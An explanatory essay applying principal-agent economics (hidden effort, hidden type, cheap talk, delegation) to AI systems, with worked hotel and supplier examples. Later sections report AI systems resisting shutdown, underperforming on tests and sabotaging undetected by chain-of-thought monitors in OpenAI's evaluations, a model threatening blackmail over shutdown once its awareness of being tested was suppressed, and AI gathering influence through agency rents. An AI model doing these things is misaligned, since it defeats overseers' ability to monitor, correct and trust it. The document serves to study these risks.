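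The conflict is harmless in this sense because the contract can adjust the manager's pay to account for it. Suppose a hotel manager would give up 3,000 a year to hire his cousin as head chef. If the cousin's cooking would cost the owner 10,000 a year, she forbids it and pays the manager 3,000 more than he would accept if he could hire the cousin. If it would cost her only 2,000, she allows it and pays him 3,000 less than she would have to if she forbade it. Either way, they choose the arrangement worth most to the two of them together, even though they still disagree about the cousin.

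The phrase "at the agent's cost" covers the 10,000 that the owner paid her manager to take on the burden of hard work. A manager who enjoyed filling hotels would have worked just as hard without it, so the payment comes entirely from a difference in what the two managers want. Economists count it as a real cost of the work because they take the agent's preferences as given when they define the first best. If the burden had been 35,000, more than the 30,000 that hard work brings in, the owner would have settled for a half-empty hotel, and the measured agency cost would have been zero.

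Even in the first best, the owner has to pay the manager as much as his other job would and bear the risks that nobody controls. If the June festival moves to another town, the manager still gets his flat pay and the owner loses the income from the empty rooms. Observing an agent's type doesn't improve it, so a builder of type 22 still costs 2 more than a builder of type 20, but an owner who can tell them apart can hire the type 20 builder.

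### Who gains

The principal gains the whole agency cost when she goes from observing neither type nor effort to observing both. In the supplier example, her average profit rises by 20, of which 16 comes from the supplier's lost rent and 4 from eliminating waste. The high-cost supplier sells more units than before but makes no profit on them.

An agent who earns no rent when his type or effort is hidden loses nothing when it is observed. Goldstein makes this point in the lecture slides *Moral Hazard* about a risk-averse manager, who gets his outside option whether or not the owner can see his effort. The manager should therefore be indifferent to being watched, while a low-cost supplier or an agent with no money would lose rent and so has good reason to resist.

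The owner could pay the supplier 16 on average to reveal its costs and still be 4 better off. In the standard model she doesn't have to, because she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This assumption affects how the gains are divided, but not whether the waste ends. Mackie-Mason notes that a change in the agent's outside option alters each side's share but leaves the contract efficient. If the builder's other job paid 6 instead of 5, its fee would rise to 8 and it would still save 4 on the bills.

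### Seeing only one of the two

Observing an agent's type does not reveal its effort. In the earlier project examples, the owner knew the agent's burden, wealth and attitude to risk, but she still lost money because she could not see whether the agent worked. Observing an agent's output also does not necessarily reveal its type. The owner counted every unit the supplier delivered, but she still had to pay a rent because she did not know what each unit had cost the supplier.

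The same problem can arise when the principal sees effort. Suppose the hotel owner can tell exactly how hard her manager works but not how much he minds. Hard work is equally likely to be a burden of 10,000 to him, as before, or only 4,000. If she wants hard work from both types, she has to pay 50,000, and the keener manager, whose burden is 4,000, keeps a rent of 6,000. If nine managers in ten were keen, she would do better to offer a choice of 44,000 for hard work or 40,000 for the minimum. Her average profit would rise from 50,000 to 53,400. But the reluctant manager would choose the minimum, and his hotel would be half empty even though his hard work would have been worth more than its burden.

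### When one observation is enough

In some cases, a single observation removes both problems. Suppose the owner of the new kitchen sees the bills but neither the builder's type nor its effort. A builder of type 20 can save 2 instead of 4 and present bills of 18, which is what she expects from a hard-working builder of type 22. The type 20 builder then collects the fee of 7 for a burden of only 0.5, which is 1.5 more than its outside option.

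The owner can make posing as type 22 less attractive by asking a builder of that type to save only 2. A type 20 builder that posed as type 22 would then make no effort, and an extra fee of 0.5 is enough to stop it from posing. The owner spends 24.5 on average, compared with 24 if she could observe both type and effort.

Laffont and Martimort call this "false moral hazard", because luck plays no part and the builder's effort follows directly from its type and the bills. If the owner observes effort, she can add it to the bills to find the type, and if she observes the type, she can subtract the bills from it to find the effort.

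The principal can deduce the type this way only if she knows how type and effort combine to produce the result. If subcontractors' prices also vary by chance, bills of 18 from a builder that visibly saved 4 suggest type 22 but don't prove it. The type must also affect the result. Once the owner knows how hard a manager worked, she may be able to infer his talent from his bookings, but not his dislike of the work. This is why the keener manager kept his rent of 6,000 even though she saw all his effort.

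Another exception is an agent that the principal knows shares her goals. It needs no incentive, so once she has observed its type, she doesn't need to observe its effort. The theory of teams, an earlier branch of economics, deals with organizations whose members all want the same thing. Their remaining problem is to get the right information to whoever has to act on it.

Partly shared goals may be enough for some choices but not for others. If the hotel manager values a dollar of the owner's profit a third as much as a dollar of his own, he will work hard without a bonus, because a third of 30,000 makes up for his burden of 10,000. But he will still take a perk that is worth 3,000 to him and costs her 8,000.

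### Dividing up the loss

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, compares a series of benchmarks to study how much of a principal's loss comes from each thing she cannot observe. In the full model, an AI agent repeatedly reports private information about itself and then takes actions the principal may not see. Tests can limit which claims the agent can make. Removing these features one at a time gives simpler problems. When nothing is hidden, the result is the first best. Hidden information alone gives one second best, and hidden action alone gives another. Tian finds that removing either problem does not generally restore the first best while the other remains, and that neither second best is always worse than the other.

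A model in Laffont and Martimort's textbook shows how the two problems can overlap. Suppose the supplier from the earlier example signs its contract before it knows its cost. It can then work on its production method, which raises the chance of a low cost from 0.25 to 0.5 but imposes a burden of 5. The supplier has no money, so the owner always has to cover its production costs.

| What the owner sees | Her average profit |
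|---|---|
| Effort and cost | 95 |
| Cost only | 90 |
| Effort only | 80 |
| Neither | 80 |

If the principal sees neither cost nor effort, a low-cost supplier gets a rent of 32, as before. This rent is enough to make the supplier work, because working raises the chance of getting it by 0.25, which is worth 8, and the burden of working is only 5. Observing effort alone therefore saves the principal nothing. If she sees only the cost, she can lower the rent to 20, the least that makes the work worthwhile. If she sees both, she pays 5 for the work.

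The owner loses 15 when she sees neither effort nor cost. There is no single correct way to divide this loss between hidden effort and hidden cost, because the value of seeing one depends on whether she already sees the other. Seeing effort is worth 5 if she already sees the cost and 0 if she does not. Seeing the cost is worth 15 if she already sees effort and 10 if she does not.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Laffont and Martimort describe an insurer that knows neither how risky its customers are nor how carefully they behave. To keep high-risk customers careful, it has to make them bear part of any loss, which makes it more expensive to stop them from posing as low-risk customers. The insurer responds by giving low-risk customers even less cover than it would if only their risk were hidden.

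Tian warns against treating the costs in the AI model as separate sums of money, because they enter the calculation in different ways. In a single period, the principal's profit is the average over types η, where a higher η is a better type, of

u + v − Λ(η)u_η − Λ(η)κ(η)

minus whatever the lowest type receives above its outside option. The first two terms are the value of the task to the agent and to the principal. The third is the rent for hidden information. In it, u_η is how much more a slightly better type would gain from the same task, and Λ(η) is the proportion of agents with a better type divided by how common type η is. When the relationship lasts for several periods, this term also depends on how well the agent's first type predicts its later ones. If half of any difference persists from each period to the next, only an eighth of it is left after three.

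This formula has no separate term for hidden action, which reduces profit by ruling out contracts under which the agent would not follow the principal's instructions.

The last term comes from limits on testing. Tian assumes that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one, so a test can expose exaggerated claims but not deliberate underperformance. Such a test would not have helped the hotel owner, because her low-cost supplier gained by appearing worse than it was. κ is any further rent that better types receive because the principal has to deter lies in only one direction. It is never negative and may be zero under the best contract.

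A free test cannot hurt a principal who can commit to a contract, because it rules out some lies and makes no new ones possible. Tian calls the problem with all three features the fourth best and the same problem without tests a third best, but says that these labels describe combinations of problems and do not rank them.

In the benchmarks without hidden action, the principal chooses the agent's action directly rather than just observing it. Tian notes that observation alone may achieve less if the terms of the contract are restricted. For example, if the hotel owner could watch the builder but had to pay the same fee whatever she saw, the builder would make no effort to save her money.

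## How does an AI delegate differ from the agent in these models?

Suppose the hotel owner replaces her manager with an AI system that sets room prices, answers guests and orders supplies. She still delegates a task and cares about the result. But in the models, the manager already has his own preferences when he is hired, could take another job and works for pay. All three conditions change when the agent is software.

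It is not obvious that software counts as an agent. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a paper on delegating tasks to AI, applies the word to anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. By this definition, a robot can be described as an agent while it is working and as a piece of metal when its owner scraps it. Likewise, an AI system "wants" a full hotel if that description helps people predict what it will do, whether or not it feels anything.

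### Goals that come from training

Contract theory takes the agent's goals as given, so the hotel owner can only choose terms that give her manager a reason to act differently. The builder of an AI system has to decide what the system's goals should be.

Korinek and Balwit identify three steps at which this can go wrong. The principal has to work out what she wants, she has to convey it correctly, and the agent has to turn it into the right actions. If the hotel owner asks for full rooms when she wants profit, the system may fill the hotel by charging ten a night. A principal who knows what she wants can still fail to convey it. In one of their examples, a developer wants a hiring tool without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data, but the tool still picks up the bias from names, addresses and schools.

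They also argue that paying a person and programming a machine are more alike than they seem. Anyone who fully knows an agent's goals and circumstances can work out its actions, so a principal can get the actions she wants by changing either. Incentives are then a workaround for a principal who cannot reprogram her agent's dislike of hard work, much as programmers write workarounds for old software they cannot replace. Parents and army officers do some reprogramming when they try to instil goals directly. But the two methods differ in cost. The owner has to compensate her manager for the burden of the work every year, while a developer who gets the goals right once can copy the system as often as she likes.

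LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that human agents have values of their own, but an AI system has only the objective that somebody programmed into it. Conflict between the AI and its principal therefore arises only because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. LaCroix adds that even a perfect objective would leave problems if one side knew things the other did not. For example, a hotel's pricing system that shared all the owner's aims could still sell the rooms she had promised to a wedding party if she had forgotten to mention the wedding.

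"Programmed" is too strong a word for systems that learn their behaviour from data. A developer chooses the data and how to score the system's answers, but the system may end up pursuing goals that match neither her intentions nor the scoring. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes an AI model's preferences as ingrained by training, possibly at odds with the user's, and not under the user's direct control. The hotel owner did not train her system, so she has to take its goals as given, just as she did with the manager. She also cannot observe its type, and the developer may not be able to either.

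In Immorlica and colleagues' model, the AI's preferences depend only on its conversation with the user and on the facts, not on what happens afterwards. A human consultant may want a project to succeed because it will look good on her CV, but the AI has no such reason to care. If its developer trained it to give advice that seems helpful at the time, it may dwell on whatever is surprising about a product instead of giving a balanced view. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which a rational user gains nothing from such advice even though all of it is accurate.

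Most users also share their AI system with the company that built it. In another example from the same paper, the user states how much she values each option, and the system picks the one with the highest stated value minus a penalty set by the developer. Say the hotel owner wants an advertisement and values a boastful draft at 10 and a plain one at 8. If the developer's penalty for boasting is 5, the system writes the plain one. She can get the boastful one by claiming it is worth 15 to her. Here the principal, not the agent, has private information and misreports it. Misreporting can also leave her worse off if she isn't sure which drafts the system can produce.

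### Pay, outside options and risk

An AI system earns no wage, but it needs computing power to run, so computing power is the nearest substitute for pay. Much of the algebra still applies with this substitution. For example, a task might take either four or eight hours of computing, and only the system knows which. If it takes four, the system can ask for eight and use the other four for its own purposes, which is how the low-cost supplier earned its rent.

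The spare hours benefit the system only if it has goals of its own and can carry the benefit beyond the current task. A system that its owner shuts down after every task can do so only by using those hours to copy itself, acquire hardware or win people over. In either case, a principal who could see how the system used each hour would detect the spare hours.

The manager's outside option was another job at 40,000 a year. The AI system cannot leave for a better offer, but its supplier can refuse to sell, so the owner still has to pay the supplier's price. If the supplier has few rivals, that price may be high no matter how closely she watches the system.

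The owner also had to compensate the manager for the burden of working hard, which was 10,000. As far as anyone knows, software bears no such burden when it spends longer looking for the best room price. The extra work uses electricity and chips, but the owner pays for those herself, so she can weigh the cost against the benefit without having to persuade anyone. The system might still stop work too early, which would look something like laziness, if the developer had favoured short answers in training to save computing.

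An AI system that did not mind variation in its rewards would not need the extra 4 that the risk-averse agent received for bearing risk. But the owner could not sell the project to it, as she could to a risk-neutral human, because an AI system has no money.

Limited liability, which gave the human agent a rent when he had no money, would also protect an AI system that valued computing power. But the owner can take much more from software than from an employee, because she can delete or alter it. Whether the system would count that as a loss depends on its goals. If the system harms a guest, the owner or the developer has to pay any damages.

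An AI system may never have had several of the agency problems described in textbooks. It has no relatives to hire, no use for a luxurious office, and no next job to plan for. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make a similar point in *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay on how long AI could keep institutions stable, noting that nearly all humans have other desires, such as survival, status and sex, alongside whatever goal an employer gives them.

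In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article on how agency law and economics can help control AI, Kolt (2026) argues that AI agents often fail for lack of competence, whereas the problem with human agents is usually motivation. His example is a customer service system that misstates a company's policy when it meets an unfamiliar case. A bonus would not have prevented the error, because the system was not withholding effort.

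### When penalties have no effect

In the contract with full observation, the builder worked because he would otherwise have lost his fee. Write g for what an agent gains by disobeying, m for the probability that the principal notices, p for the penalty and b for how much each unit of the penalty matters to the agent. The agent obeys if

m × b × p ≥ g

For the builder, g was 2. With perfect observation m is 1, and b was also 1 because he cared about money, so a penalty of just over 2 was enough to deter him. Observation helps by raising m, but if b is 0, the left-hand side is 0 no matter how closely the principal watches or how severe the penalty is. Such an agent will disobey whenever it has anything to gain, even when she can see it doing so. If its goals match hers, g is 0 and it obeys without being watched or threatened.

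Kolt reviews the usual methods of controlling agents and finds that most assume b is positive. Pay for performance relies on self-interest, which he thinks AI agents arguably lack. Fines, prison and disgrace deter only agents who want to avoid them. He notes that companies cannot be imprisoned either, and that the makers of AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations, so penalties might still work indirectly, through the makers.

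A developer could try to raise b by building a system that valued its own money or freedom. Kolt warns that this might backfire. A system that wanted resources for itself would have a conflict of interest with everyone it worked for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Raising b this way may therefore also raise g in the condition above.

Some researchers expect AI systems to resist shutdown even if nobody designs them to, because a system cannot pursue its goal once it is switched off. The threat of shutdown might then influence the system's behavior, but it would also give the system a reason to hide anything that could get it shut down. A principal might do better to offer the system something it wants, if it had reason to believe her promise.

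When an agent responds to neither threats nor offers, the principal can still use what she observes to select, correct, replace or block it. The earlier project brings in 20 on average if the agent works and 10 if it idles. If half of the available AI systems would work and half would idle, one chosen at random brings in 15 on average. A principal who could inspect them first would always pick one that works and get 20 on average, without paying or punishing it. If every available system would idle, she would gain nothing from the inspection and would have to correct one, for example by having its developer retrain it.

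Correcting software can be far more effective than correcting people, because a developer who fixes one copy can fix all of them. But a fault she misses is present in every copy, so replacing one copy with another does not help.

The timing of observation also matters more. A manager who knows that the owner will read the accounts in December behaves better in June. If penalties do not affect an agent, the prospect of review does not change its behavior, and the accounts can only help the owner decide what to do next. To block a harmful act, she has to foresee and understand it before it takes effect. Kolt doubts that people can do this for systems that work at superhuman speed and scale, particularly where the quality of a decision is hard to judge even afterwards. AI monitors could keep up, but he points out that they may have the same faults as the systems they watch.

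### Institutions run by AI

Finnveden and colleagues describe an organization that depends entirely on these other uses of observation. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that kept to their founders' goals for millions of years, provided that most of the world's economic and military power backed those institutions.

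Governments today must rely on soldiers and officials who have their own aims, and some fall because the army stages a coup or doesn't stop one. An institution that had automated those jobs with loyal AI systems would no longer face that danger. It would keep the systems loyal without pay or punishment. It could test them in simulated crises, reset them often to a state it had already checked, and perhaps read their thoughts directly. Systems with less exposure to new information would supervise those with more. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and have them compare their conclusions.

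This is probably the most optimistic account of what observation could do for a principal, although Finnveden and colleagues worry that the principal might have terrible goals. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that they are likely, and they accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the intended goals. They think their version of the problem is easier than the usual one because a dominant institution has no competitors, so it can use slow and expensive methods and stop others from using less reliable AI. The hotel owner has rivals, so she can't spend years checking her pricing system before she uses it.

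Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that an AI system's goals would remain stable. The system has to keep learning to be useful, and if its values are spread through everything else it has learned, as human values seem to be, new experience may shift them. To prevent this, an institution could keep its systems away from arguments that might unsettle them, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. The resulting losses would be what Jensen and Meckling call an agency cost, like the good contracts a manager misses because he has agreed to a spending limit. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that frequently resetting the systems could be seriously wrong if their welfare matters morally.

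### Does the agency literature count against AI risk?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed about what the theory implies for the dangers of AI. Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, these stand-ins gradually diverge from what people want, and some systems come to seek influence. Hanson read this as a claim that more capable AI systems would collect so much more agency rent that people would end up worse off than before. He argued that anyone who expects this should have to explain why AI would be so different from the cases in a large and robust literature. Most models in that literature produce modest rents.

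Christiano thinks ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario if AI systems accumulated them until they had more influence over the future than people did. People might be richer but have lost most of their influence over the future, and if some systems later turned to violence, people could end up worse off than before. An agency model would not capture this, because it measures what the agent gets from the job and not what the agent does with it. If the hotel manager saved his 8,000 a year and eventually used it to open a rival hotel, the cost of his contract in the model would still be 8,000 a year.

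The two agree that AI systems would get rich only through rents, since otherwise the wealth they produce goes to their owners. Christiano's reply shows that modest rents do not refute his scenario, but the theory does not support the scenario either. Poor monitoring alone gives an agent no rent. An AI system that could not keep anything between tasks could not accumulate wealth, and nobody has yet worked out how large the rents would be for more durable systems.

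Small changes to the models' assumptions can also reverse their conclusions. In Rasmusen's example with two tasks, a flat wage got most of the possible surplus from an agent that had to work the whole day and none from an agent that could idle. Economists built these models for employees, insurers and suppliers, so the absence of a catastrophe in them is weak evidence about AI. Hanson objects that this complaint applies to any theory, because every theory rests on unproven assumptions.

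His objection is fair against a general distrust of economics, but less persuasive against doubts about a particular assumption that is likely to fail, such as the assumption that the principal can reason at least as well as the agent. Economists have written very few models in which she reasons less well. When they study unequal reasoning, they usually model a company that exploits its customers' mistakes, so the principal is the better reasoner. A hotel owner who cannot follow her system's pricing strategy does not know which prices to reward, even if she sees them all, and the system may have options she has never thought of.

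Most of the literature also assumes that someone can enforce the contract. One defence of this assumption is that people would soon stop using AI systems they could not control. This seems right when people notice failures early and can undo them. It is less reassuring if a business or an army already depends on the system by the time anyone notices the failure.

### What developers could observe in 2026

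All of this depends on how much of an AI system's goals and conduct people can observe. By late 2026, developers could record an AI system's conduct far more completely than any employer can record a manager's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that automatic monitoring checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools, and that this uses significant computing power.

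It is harder to tell why a model does something. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI reports that this works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected too.

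OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It has found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra the better behaved of the two models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the other model. That is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good conduct when the model has also become better at avoiding them. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading the chain of thought.

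Developers' choices affect how readable that reasoning is. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reported that looped Transformers, a new design feature in Astra, alarmed safety experts. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

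Researchers can also look inside a model directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to use, now or later. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The word "spider" appeared in the model's internal activity, although the model never wrote it. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the method had found something the model was using to reach its answer.

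The researchers also tried the method on a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model received an ordinary coding request, the method found "secretly" and "fraud" among its internal words, even when the code looked unremarkable. This comes close to observing an agent's type before its conduct reveals it. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a few suspicious words fall far short of a full account of a model's goals. The readable part holds only a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues believe their method captures even this part only approximately and incompletely.

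One experiment bears on how far a principal can trust what she sees in a test. Researchers placed Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never resorted to blackmail, but its internal patterns included ones for the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

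## Does observing goals and conduct reveal what the agent knows?

A principal who could read an AI system's goals and record everything it did might still not know what the system knew about its task. Principals often delegate to an agent because of what it knows. Laffont and Martimort quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1968 that the agent "has been selected for his specialized knowledge" and that the principal can never hope to check the agent's performance completely.

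Suppose a hotel manager turns away a tour company that wants forty rooms in April. The owner knows what the manager wants and sees exactly what he does. But he has heard that the company is about to go bankrupt, and she hasn't, so she can't tell whether he was right to refuse. A contract requiring him to turn away only customers who wouldn't pay would not help, because she couldn't tell whether he had followed it.

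Aghion and Tirole (1997) note in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that models of monitoring assume both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. Watching an agent can deter such actions, but it helps much less when only the agent knows which action is right.

### Advice from an agent with a known bias

The owner could ask the manager what he knows and then decide for herself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much an adviser will reveal when his interests differ from those of the person he advises, and both know exactly how they differ. Economists call this cheap talk, because the adviser faces no direct penalty for any message he sends and the listener can't check it.

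Suppose the owner has to decide what share of the hotel to open next spring. The best share for her equals demand, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager knows θ, but he always wants to open 0.1 more than she does, because running a larger hotel looks good on his CV. If she opens a share y, their losses are

owner: (y − θ)²  manager: (y − θ − 0.1)²

With no advice, she opens half the hotel and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

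If she believed any figure the manager gave her, he would add 0.1 to the truth. If she subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2. An exact figure is therefore never credible, but a vague statement can be. Suppose he says "quiet" when demand is below 0.3 and "busy" when it is above. She then opens 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When demand is exactly 0.3, he would like to open 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers the result of saying "quiet" at any lower demand and "busy" at any higher demand.

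Splitting demand evenly into "quiet" (below 0.5) and "busy" (above 0.5) would not work. The principal would open 0.25 if the agent said "quiet" and 0.75 if he said "busy". When demand was 0.45, he would want her to open 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he would say "busy" when the truth was "quiet".

A third word would not work either. Take two neighbouring ranges of widths w₁ and w₂. At the boundary between them, the manager's favourite share is 0.1 above the boundary, and it lies midway between the owner's two responses only if

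w₂ − w₁ = 4 × 0.1

Each range must therefore be 0.4 wider than the one below it, so three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2. With two ranges, the owner's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is the lowest expected loss possible with his advice, but it isn't guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which she ignores whatever he says.

Sobel and Crawford prove that under standard assumptions every equilibrium divides the possible facts into ranges like these. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

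The manager also loses from this. His expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if he could convince her of the exact truth. So before he learns what demand will be, he would be glad to let her observe what he learns.

### Letting the agent decide

The owner can do better by letting the manager choose. He will always open 0.1 too much, so she loses 0.01, about a third of what she loses by taking his advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal prefers delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

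She can do better still by setting a limit on his choice. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace this problem to a 1977 work by Bengt Holmström, who proved that in a case like this one the principal should allow every choice within a single interval. The limit starts to bind at a level of demand θ̂ that satisfies

θ̂ + bias = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂]

The right-hand side is the average demand when demand is at least θ̂. With a bias of 0.1, θ̂ is 0.8 and the cap is 0.9. If the owner knew only that demand was at least 0.8, she would choose 0.9 herself. The cap lowers her expected loss to about 0.0087.

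The same calculation for other biases gives these expected losses:

| Manager's bias | Owner takes his advice | Manager decides | Manager decides up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the bias is 0.3, the manager's advice is worthless to the owner, and letting him decide without limits is worse for her than ignoring him. But she still gains by letting him decide up to a cap of 0.7. His knowledge becomes useless to her only when the bias reaches 0.5.

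*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single interval of options is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. But if the agent's bias changes sharply with the facts, the principal may do better to offer only two options.

Delegation also requires the owner not to interfere. If the manager opens 0.6, the owner can infer that demand is 0.5 and will want to close some rooms. If he expected her to do that, he would choose differently, and his choice would amount to biased advice. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

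These models also assume that the agent's pay cannot depend on its decision. If the losses are in money and the manager signs his contract before he learns what demand will be, the owner could charge him 0.02 for every tenth of the hotel he opens and raise his fixed pay to compensate. The charge would exactly cancel his wish to open more, so he would open the share she wanted. A known bias therefore does lasting damage only when money can't correct it, as with an AI system that has no money or doesn't care about it.

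### When the conflict depends on the facts

The manager's bias was the same at every level of demand, so knowing his goals told the owner how far to trust him. But the size of a conflict often depends on facts that only the agent knows. A pricing system designed to fill as many rooms as possible may serve the owner well in a busy month and lose her a lot of money in a quiet one. If only the system knows the level of demand, she could know its goal exactly and still not know whether it conflicts with hers that month.

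In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain that advice can be better than full delegation in such cases. They tested this in a laboratory, where managers chose one of three projects and only workers knew which of four situations applied. Both sides preferred the same project in three of the situations and had opposed preferences in the fourth. Managers could ask the worker for a message or let the worker choose, and they could rule out some projects.

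Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when they didn't. Their messages conveyed more information than the simpler equilibria predicted, and managers often kept the decision for themselves. Managers who did delegate removed more projects when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But managers' choice between delegating and asking for advice did not vary significantly with the likelihood of conflict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may have given even self-interested workers a reason to keep their messages informative. A company using an AI adviser could not count on the same effect unless it knew how the system responded to trust.

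### Authority without information

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An owner who knows nothing about a manager's proposal can reject it, but she does best to approve it if their interests are close enough. The manager then has real authority, although the owner keeps formal authority. The more decisions she keeps, the less time she has to study each one, and the more often she approves something she would have rejected had she studied it. For the same reason, a person who must approve every action of an AI system may have little control over it.

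In their model, the agent also has to find out which project is best. Suppose an owner and a manager must choose one of several renovations, which look alike until someone investigates them. The owner's favourite is worth 10 to her and 0.5 to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth 1 to him and 9 to her. She has an even chance of learning what the renovations are worth. He can choose any probability e of learning this, but the effort lowers his payoff by e²/2. If neither learns anything, they renovate nothing, because some renovations would be disastrous.

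If the owner keeps the final say, the manager knows that half the time she will choose her own favourite whatever he finds. He therefore investigates only enough to have a 0.5 chance of success, and her expected gain is 7.25. If she gives him the final say, he investigates more, raising that chance to 0.75. He then picks his own favourite whenever he can, but her expected gain still rises to 8.

Authority also affects what the agent is willing to tell the principal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent she cannot overrule always gains when she is better informed, but a subordinate may keep quiet because a well-informed principal is more likely to overrule him.

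Ball and Gao study a principal who lets an agent choose within limits, when the agent has to investigate to become informed. If the agent's bias is small, she should forbid the choices close to the one it would make if it knew nothing. For example, a hotel manager who hadn't checked the bookings would have to open too much of the hotel or too little, which gives him a reason to check. Under certain conditions on the cost of investigating, she prefers an agent with a slight bias to one with none. An unbiased agent's uninformed choice is the one she would also make without information, so forbidding it hurts her more.

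If an owner could observe a manager's research and tie the manager's pay to it, the owner would not need to hand over a decision or forbid a sensible option to get the research done. Observing effort can therefore help produce knowledge, even though it doesn't reveal what the agent has learned.

### When the goals are identical

If the manager wanted exactly what the owner wanted, he would have no reason to distort his advice. With no bias, the best two-word split is at 0.5, and the owner's expected loss is 0.021 instead of 0.031. More words would lower it further. The remaining problem would be the resources it takes to pass on information and use it, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied in the theory of teams.

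Suppose each yes-or-no question the owner asks takes time worth 0.005. The first question cuts her expected loss from 0.083 to 0.021, and the second cuts it to 0.005. A third would save less than 0.004, so she stops after two, although the manager would gladly answer more. She could avoid the remaining loss by letting him decide, but then she would have to tell him anything relevant that only she knew, such as her promise to the wedding party.

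Luis Garicano's 2000 model applies similar reasoning to whole organizations. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass unusual ones to specialists, so few people have to learn the rare solutions. Nobody in the model has a conflicting goal, but learning and asking for help still take time. *Communication and Influence*, a paper on how people in organizations choose whom to talk to, cites studies that found corporate leaders spend upwards of 80 percent of their working time communicating.

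### Weighing alignment against accuracy and reach

In the models of Dessein and of Aghion and Tirole, the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic for AI systems. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, they ask when a principal should delegate to a system if she is unsure of its goals and beliefs. Their answer depends on how well the system is aligned with her values, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the options it has.

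They first consider a principal who would let the agent make any decision at all. If the two have the same values, she should do this only if she totally trusts its beliefs, a condition they take from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a renovation to earn at least 50,000, for example, she must expect at least 50,000 too. The condition is stricter if their values may differ. The agent must then prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning everything the agent believed and wanted. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that such general delegation requires nearly perfect alignment.

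Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, Alice can choose whether to open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not hold. If he shared her goals, letting him decide would get her 2.33 on average. But he values every result either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so letting him decide gets her only 1.92. The loss from his bias exceeds the gain from his knowledge, so she should decide for herself.

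This conclusion can reverse when the agent has options that the principal lacks. In another example, Alice can open only three boxes, while Bob can also open two others that never hold a loss. If each of them faces one of their boxes at random, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9. She would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her 1. Extra options can also do harm, since an AI system may have some that are far worse for her than anything she could do herself.

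Herrmann and colleagues assume that the system has consistent beliefs and goals, and they acknowledge that real AI systems often don't. The principal also needs some idea of which decisions the system will face. She could learn this by delegating repeatedly and tracking the results, but that is a poor method when a single bad decision could be disastrous.

### Reading beliefs as well as goals

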